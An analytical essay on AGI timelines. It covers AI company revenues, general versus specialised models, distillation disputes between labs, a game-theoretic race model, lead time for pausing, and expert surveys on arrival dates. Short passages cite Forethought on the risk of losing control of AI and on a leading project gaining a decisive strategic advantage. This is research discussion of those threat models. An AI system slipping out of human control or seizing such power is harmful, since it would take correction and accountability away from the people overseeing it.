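Anthropic's sales have since grown faster than its costs. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company has also benefited from economies of scale. Its spending on computing nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

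The table compares the two companies in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million | About $10.9 billion |
| Where the figures come from | A filing with the US securities regulator | Unnamed people with knowledge of the company's finances |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because securities law penalises companies for false statements in such filings. Its net loss for the nine months was about $104 billion, far larger than its operating loss. But most of the net loss came from changes in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing.

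OpenAI's revenue figure comes from one person, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The loss figure also comes from a single source, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports second-hand. The Straits Times reports that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so accounting may explain some of the gap between them.

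Annualised revenue, the number that appears most often in headlines, needs more care. OpenAI calculates it by adding subscription revenue to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it can be much higher than what a growing company has actually earned. In September 2026 investors put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion, while the company's own measure was about $50 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), the investors had started from an estimate of $40 billion, made using Anthropic's method of counting, and then applied a 70% growth rate that OpenAI had given them.

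It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

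These sums show strong demand for general models, but they are weaker evidence that customers are paying for generality. Anthropic overtook OpenAI partly because of its coding tool, and five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company with an excellent model that could only write software might have competed for much of that money.

### Contests between general and specialised systems

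Competitive programming offers an unusually close comparison, because one company tried both approaches on the same problems. El-Kishky and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe how OpenAI prepared a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. They took o1, a general reasoning model, and gave it further reinforcement learning on programming problems. They then designed a procedure for choosing its answers:

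1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Run the programs on 256 test inputs written with the model's help, and group those that produce identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned score and the results of the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added almost 60. The system passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 only when the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, which brought its score to 362.

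OpenAI later tried its next general model, o3, on the same problems. The researchers gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 396. During training, it had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi. It often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one. On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-like ratings, o1 reached 1,673, o1-ioi 2,214 and o3 2,724.

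Two facts weaken this result. OpenAI itself scored o3, after the contest. It had also trained o3, the newer model, with much more computation than o1, so the two systems differed in more than specialisation. A better test would have added the o1-ioi procedure to o3 and checked whether it still helped.

Later work suggests that such procedures still help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, combined OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a similar method of grouping and ranking programs. They reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, which they describe as a first for an open-weight model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) specialises the models themselves, using selected problems, synthetic examples of reasoning and reinforcement learning on programs that a computer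 can run and check. The specialist still starts from a general model, and specialisation appears to improve whichever one is current, though the next general model may then overtake the result.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, but people first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

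A year later an advanced version of Gemini, the company's general model, read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model. Google DeepMind says it prepared Gemini for the contest with extra training in multi-step reasoning, a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints about olympiad problems. AlphaProof still has one advantage, because a computer can verify its Lean proofs while an expert has to read ordinary ones.

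Specialised systems still lead in protein structure and weather forecasting. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather (*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, 2023). GraphCast uses two snapshots of the atmosphere, taken six hours apart, to predict its state six hours later, and repeats the process on its own predictions to forecast up to ten days ahead. It has about 37 million parameters, roughly 1,900 times fewer than Chinchilla, and beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

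This is roughly what one would expect from research on transfer. Weather and protein research have large datasets, clear scores and data that do not resemble prose, so a model gains little from training on internet text. Office jobs have none of these features. Specialised science models are also poor evidence that general ones have stalled, because a general agent can run AlphaFold or GraphCast as a tool. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, so under their approach the agent would deserve credit for the result.

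### Help with building the next model

AI developers also want a capable coding and research agent because it can help build its successor. It can write training software, run experiments, invent practice problems and grade other models' answers. A law firm's model does not help build the next one in this way. Financial Express reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. People may still decide what to build and check whether it is right, so this figure does not measure Claude's share of all the work. It also does not measure how much faster research goes.

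This motive gives developers more reason to build some skills than others. AI research draws on programming, mathematics, reading papers and working out why an experiment failed, so a model that could only write code would not be enough. But the model would not need to understand nursing or employment law. A developer that cared mostly about automating research, perhaps because it feared a rival would do so first, might reach the Automated Coder milestone well before it had anything most people would call AGI.

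### Proposals for other kinds of AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead expected AI to advance through a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together, they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need wide-ranging goals of its own. For example, a company planning a bridge could use one service to propose designs, another to test them and a third to estimate the cost, and people would choose between the results.

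Drexler's picture fits the way people use AI better than the way companies build it. Much present-day use consists of bounded jobs that end when the user has an answer, and one agent often hands parts of a job to others. Yet these services mostly run on the same few general models, because adapting one of those is cheaper than building a new one for each task. Drexler accepted that a system with broad knowledge could safely do narrow work. Agents sold to pursue a goal for hours are harder to reconcile with his view. Customers want them because checking every intermediate step takes up the time they hoped to save.

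Nvidia researchers Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models suit agents because most of an agent's steps are repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose that a company record its agent's calls to a large model, group them by task, train a small model for each group and keep the large model for the difficult steps. They judged that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents.

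Small models cost less per call, but those savings can disappear if someone has to redo the job. Errors compound, so if an agent's success rate per step drops from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake falls from about 37% to 13%. The proposal therefore depends on knowing in advance which steps are easy. Small models also usually begin with general pretraining, and developers often train them on answers from larger ones. Wider use of small models would not end demand for frontier models, but it could divert some of the revenue that pays for the next training run and so delay AGI a little.

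Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, objects more to AI systems being autonomous than to their being general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability, so its answers would be less certain when the theories disagreed. The system would have no goals. It could help human scientists, and it could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

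The main difficulty is that a good enough predictor is close to being an agent. Engineers could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer automatically and report back the result. The proposal therefore needs controls on how people use the system as well as a way to train it. It also has to compete with agents that companies can already sell. If it did prevail, its effect on timelines would depend on the definition of AGI. A Scientist AI could match people on most cognitive questions and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

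The journalist Brian Merchant gave a more sceptical account of the developers' motives in *AI Generated Business* (2024), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. He argued that the promise of AGI had served OpenAI as a substitute for a business model. Investors may tolerate larger losses from a company that says it is about to automate most human work than from an ordinary software firm.

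Anthropic's accounts are now fairly good evidence against Merchant's explanation, since the company sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year and nearly covers its operating costs. But they don't show what persuaded investors before those sales existed, when the explanation was most plausible. It is still somewhat plausible for OpenAI, which spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns and, according to Hindustan Times, has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

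## How rivalry and copying affect the date of arrival

When one AI developer finds a better method, its rivals often have something similar within months. This narrows the gaps between companies, but an AGI timeline is a forecast of when the first AGI will arrive anywhere, and helping the company in fifth place doesn't obviously bring that date forward. The effect on the date depends on how the leaders respond to being followed so closely, and on whether companies that use the same methods would also fail together.

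### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, o1 scored 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". But rivals could still learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training.

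Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 79.8% on the same exam. The model also had a higher Codeforces rating than o1 (2,029 against 1,673), but it did worse on graduate-level science questions. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its method, which was reinforcement learning with automatic checks of each answer's correctness and format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

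Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving format aside. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. An experimental version trained this way, without human-written examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME.

It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSeek copied. Its own researchers had published this way of scoring answers against one another before o1 appeared. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data came from web pages and e-books, some containing answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they did not add such answers on purpose. The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree. They say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*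 (2026) that DeepSeek has systematically collected American models' outputs since at least late 2024 and used them to train R1. Their list of source models includes GPT-4o, which was available in time, but not o1. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. The most important thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI may well have been the knowledge that the approach worked.

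### Other ways in which methods spread

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but they can also use it to copy a rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that distillation gives a rival powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic could not say precisely how much the three companies had gained.

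American companies do this to each other too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data.

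Open-weight releases let other developers build on a model directly. DeepSeek published R1's weights along with several smaller models distilled from it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) went further and released six models with 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each step. Another team can resume the training partway through, or change one step and see the effect.

People carry methods that never appear in a paper. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University under Tang Jie, who later founded the rival developer Z.ai, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian version of a CNN report. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former AI executive at Apple. The R1 paper marks at least five of its contributors as having left the team.

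Shared benchmarks also help rivals catch up. OpenAI's AIME score gave DeepSeek a public target and an easy way to check whether its method was working. Relying on the same benchmarks pushes developers towards whatever the popular tests measure.

### Kimi K3

A similar case came in 2026 from Moonshot, which had roughly 300 employees. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the model's weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). In early assessments, the model was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

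The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5. Moonshot denied earlier accusations of this kind, and Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for them. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that the results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, considers distillation "clearly part of the story" but attributes many of the gains to the model's size, which at 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model so far. He puts K3 at least four months behind the leaders, and more probably six.

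K3 caught up more in some areas than in others. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, in sharp contrast with R1, Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. A follower can avoid a good deal of research by copying, but still has to pay to train and run a large model.

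Distillation mostly helps companies that are behind, since a model trained to imitate a stronger one tends to approach its performance rather than exceed it. Published methods can help the leader too. If DeepSeek publishes a more efficient training algorithm, OpenAI can combine it with a much larger computing budget. Publication can therefore bring forward the arrival of the first AGI more directly than distillation can.

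### A model of the race

Close competition also affects how much caution a developer can take without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

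Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the most reckless one usually wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own. Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

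s = µ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses their formulas to work out the chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting safety would let them win. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team can choose a safety level no higher than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, where Δ is its lead over that team and e is the level of enmity between teams. Suppose e is 1 and the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2,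 and it would rather take that risk than lose. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could win only by abandoning all precautions and causing a certain disaster, so it would have no reason to try.

The public case is closest to the AI industry, since developers can see roughly where their rivals stand from benchmarks and product releases. In the model, the first team's average lead over the second is µ/(n + 1), so the lead shrinks as more teams join, and convergence would shrink it even if none did.

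Extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because they make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. With the importance of skill at µ = 10 and enmity between teams at e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. At lower enmity, when µ is small, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

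In the model, precautions slow development, so a tighter race should bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous, although the model does not include calendar time.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all teams feel the same enmity, that their capabilities are independent, and that the race ends when one team wins. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include uncertain information, unequal enmities and a gradual process instead of an immediate equilibrium. Real developers copy one another, so their capabilities are probably closer together than the model assumes. That would make leads smaller and the race more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities.

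A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects that teams need some safety for their AI to be useful in the real world. An agent that deletes its customers' files won't sell, so some precautions help a company compete. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, adds that competition can produce races to the top. Companies may examine one another's systems for flaws, or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

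That last condition is a serious limit, because customers will notice deleted files but are unlikely to notice a flaw that becomes dangerous only in a much more capable system. The model's central result, that a small lead discourages caution, holds up fairly well despite these objections, but its percentages are not estimates of real risk.

### The arithmetic of several developers

A forecaster who has estimated one developer's chance of building AGI by some date still has to decide how the other developers' chances relate to it. Suppose that each of five developers has a 20% chance.

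Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of building AGI by a given date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If either all of them succeed or none do, it is 20%. Now suppose they all use the same method, which has a 50% chance of being able to work by that date, and that if it can, each developer has an independent 40% chance of success. Each developer's overall chance is still 20% (0.5 × 0.4), but the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or 46%.

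| By the chosen date | Independent | Shared method | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| At least two succeed | 26% | 33% | 20% |
| None succeeds | 33% | 54% | 80% |

Developers that share a method are more likely to fail together than independent developers are. If at least one succeeds, however, the chance that at least two do is also higher, at 72% with a shared method compared with 39% if they are independent.

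These figures hold each developer's chance of success at 20%, which may understate the benefit of convergence. Developers usually adopt a method because it seems to work better than their old one. If the shared method had an 80% chance of working, the probability of at least one success would be 74%, higher than for the independent developers. But no amount of effort on the method can raise that probability above 80%, the chance that the method works at all.

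Convergence makes the arrival date of AGI more uncertain, and may also make it earlier. Suppose five developers used five unrelated methods, each with an independent 50% chance of being a dead end. The chance that all five were dead ends would be about 3%. If the developers shared one method, that chance would be 50%, so a forecaster should put much more probability on a long wait for a new idea. But if the shared method works, five companies improving it and learning from one another may reach AGI earlier than any of them would have alone. Early and late dates could both become more likely while the median barely changed.

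Shared methods also make each company's results evidence about the others' chances. In the 50% and 40% example, if one developer misses the date, the probability that the method could have worked by then falls from 50% to 37.5%, which cuts each of the others' chances from 20% to 15%. If all five miss it, the probability that the method could have worked falls to about 7%. If the developers were independent, one company's failure would not change the forecast for the rest.

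A developer with an unusual approach can add more to the overall chance of success than another developer using the shared method, even if its own chance is low. A sixth company using the shared method raises the chance of at least one success from 46% to 48%, while one with only a 10% chance but an unrelated method raises it to just over 51%. Researchers such as Yann LeCun are therefore worth watching even if one thinks they will probably fail.

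It is hard to say where the real industry falls between the table's columns. The leading developers use similar training methods and rely heavily on advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the independent figure is almost certainly too high. But they have different staff, finances and managers, which the all-or-none figure doesn't account for.

### Dividing and pooling computing power

Five rival developers also divide the available computing power between them. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues gives some idea of how much this holds them back. If five developers merged, each with the computing power used to train Chinchilla, they could increase both the model's size and its training text by a factor of about 2.2. The formula's predicted loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.88, about as much as it fell between Gopher and Chinchilla.

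If training budgets triple every year (an invented rate), a fivefold increase from pooling equals about 18 months of growth. If the largest company already has 40% of the total, pooling multiplies its budget by only 2.5 and saves about 10 months. The gain comes only once, because the merged project's budget then has to grow in the ordinary way.

A merger would also stop five teams from separately discovering that the same experiment fails, but it might prevent one team from trying something the others had dismissed. Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Decoder, says Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it did not have enough chips. A company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to build it.

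Pooling helps only if the merged project keeps the competitors' total budget, and rivalry is part of the reason that budget is so large. A company that fears losing customers to a better model has a strong reason to train its next one early. If each of five competitors spends as much as a single project would have, each has as much computing power as that project, and there are five attempts instead of one.

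Copying may weaken this incentive. If a rival can reproduce most of an expensive model's abilities in six months, the original developer has only six months to charge a high price for them. OpenAI complained to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 about DeepSeek's efforts to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. So far the leaders have responded by spending more, including Anthropic, whose computing bill is growing rapidly. For now, rivalry probably brings AGI closer on balance, but that could change if copying became good enough to stop investors from recovering their money.

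### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge Western AGI development into a single project, probably with close ties to the US government. Forethought considers how this would affect competition with China. Pooling computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, which would let it slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. So faster development now could reduce the pressure to race at the end.

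Several things could cancel the benefit. China might centralise its own efforts in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but would be a more tempting target. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one organisation. It also warns against being very confident that centralisation would be good.

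It also disputes the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Rising costs therefore tend to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

Pooling computing power has the most predictable effect on timelines, saving between 10 and 18 months at the invented growth rate above. Reorganising several large companies could easily use up much of that time. A merger seems likely to bring AGI forward only if it happens quickly and the researchers keep working well throughout. Expecting centralisation is therefore probably a reason to widen the range of possible dates rather than confidently move it earlier or later.

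Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a broader arrangement, in which governments would develop AGI together. If such a project included every country that could plausibly build AGI first, its members could slow down without worrying that an outsider would overtake them.

### Lead time and the cost of pausing alone

Lead time is how long the leading developer could pause before a rival caught up, and it limits how much one company can delay AGI by pausing alone. Suppose company A would build AGI in January 2030, company B in April and company C in September. If only A pauses for a year, B builds AGI in April, so the pause delays AGI by three months and A loses its lead. If A and B both pause for a year, C builds it in September, a delay of eight months. Adding more companies to the pause can extend the delay, but only until the first company outside it builds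 AGI.

If A pauses alone and B overtakes it while taking fewer precautions, the pause could delay arrival by three months and leave the world with a more dangerous system. Forethought also thinks that time is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research could use very capable AI and the risk of losing control first becomes serious. A developer that uses up its lead earlier will have none left for this period.

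The example assumes that B keeps going at the same speed after A stops. A company that relies on copying would slow down, because it would have no new outputs or published results to learn from. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "critical core" of the accused Chinese companies' AI development. If they are right, an American pause would also slow those companies considerably, and the United States would lose less of its lead than in the example. People who make the strongest accusations of copying therefore have less reason to argue that China would advance quickly during a pause. If Bakker is right that distillation cannot explain K3, Chinese developers could continue without much help.

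Theft can remove a lead much faster. A rival that steals the parameters of the leader's best model has caught up as soon as it can run them. Better security therefore gives the leader more time to pause, even if it doesn't speed up the leader's own research.

### Could the gaps reopen?

A small lead could become much more important if AI begins to speed up its own development. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when it reaches a level of capability that triples the speed of its research. Over the next four months it makes a year's progress at the old pace, while its rival makes only four months' progress, so the gap in capability triples.

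The lead in months need not change. If the rival gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level, it will cover the leader's twelve months of progress in four and remain four months behind. The leader could still pause for only four months before the rival caught up, but that four-month lead would represent three times as large a gap in capability as before.

The leader will be more months ahead if the rival cannot follow the same path. The leader might use its revenue to buy chips that the rival would otherwise have bought. It might also keep its best models for internal use, which would leave competitors with no outputs to distil and no public benchmark scores to aim for. Developers with similar products one year could then be far apart the next, and outsiders might not know.

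Forethought worries that the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. One of its proposals would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the models on sale would be about a year behind the leader's best, or only four months behind if AI tripled that pace. The rule would make it harder for one company to dominate, but it would also shorten the lead a cautious company needs to pause.

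## Forecasts from surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

The most direct way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to ask people when they expect it and combine their answers. The latest surveys, panels and prediction platforms give median dates from 2028 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from how the questions are worded and how the answers are handled, rather than from disagreement about AI.

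### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It takes the author lists of leading AI conferences and journals and emails everyone whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, which covered two conferences and drew replies from 352 of 1,634 authors. Grace, Stewart and colleagues later widened the pool to six venues and had 2,778 respondents, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing replies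 from people it had invited by mistake.

The table shows when the respondents' combined probability reaches 50% for two of the targets defined earlier, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

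Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both dates then moved much earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. The four venues added that year could explain some of this shift, but not the further shift in 2024, when AI Impacts used the same six venues.

The 2042 figure was already old when it came out, because respondents gave it three months after OpenAI announced o1 and two months before Anthropic released Claude Code.

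Cybernews, an online publication, ran a more recent but much smaller survey in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers surveyed thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median date therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. Cybernews used a much less demanding definition of AGI than AI Impacts, asking only for a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Oddly, at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI existed or would within five years and that it needed a fundamental breakthrough, since two-thirds held the first view and 52.4% the second.

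### From a few answers to a curve

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two question formats, both of which ask about probabilities instead of a single arrival year. Some respondents state how many years it will take for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others state the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years after the survey.

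The analysts then fit a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It has two adjustable numbers, and a computer chooses the values that make the squared differences between the curve and the answers as small as possible. In its simplest form the curve is

probability of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−t/θ),

where θ is the average wait in years. Suppose someone answers 5, 30 and 100 years for the three probabilities. With θ = 43, the curve gives 11%, 50% and 90% at those points, which is a close match. It also supplies a probability for every other year, such as 69% within 50 years. The analysts average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

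The curve can extend far beyond any date a respondent considered. If someone gives HLMI a 1% chance within ten years and 2% within twenty, the simple curve puts their median nearly 700 years away, even though they said nothing about later centuries.

The combined forecast also depends on how analysts aggregate individual answers. If three respondents put the probability of arrival by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. A few very high or very low forecasts affect the mean more than the median.

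### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of labour should be feasible no later than HLMI. Respondents nevertheless placed it 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years after in the 2024 survey.

AI Impacts assigns question variants at random, so the gap must come from the questions themselves rather than from cautious people choosing the occupation question. Respondents asked about "every task" may judge technology in general, while those asked about occupations may think of what surgeons and truck drivers actually do. This explanation is a guess, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large.

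Even when the definition of AGI stays the same, the format of a question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. People's answers imply later dates when they are asked how likely AGI is by a given year than when they are asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability.

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. He combined the task and occupation questions, replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve and took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean.

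| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 median for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The year 2843 is not credible because it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve centuries from now.

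Nothing in the data determines how much weight each question deserves, so Adamczewski's 2073 isn't the correct answer either. But quoting only 2047 means choosing the earlier of two answers to almost the same question, and Adamczewski found that the earlier one had received far more publicity.

The best reply to this criticism is that AI Impacts keeps every format, reports the differences between them and changes its questions very little from year to year. Comparing one survey with the next mostly cancels out a constant bias. The shift towards earlier dates since 2022, which appears in both questions, is therefore more reliable than any of the dates.

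### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its surveys in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more willing to respond, the median forecasts will be too early.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group offered payment and sent many reminders. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few left after seeing what the survey was about. The *FAQ* also cites research suggesting that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

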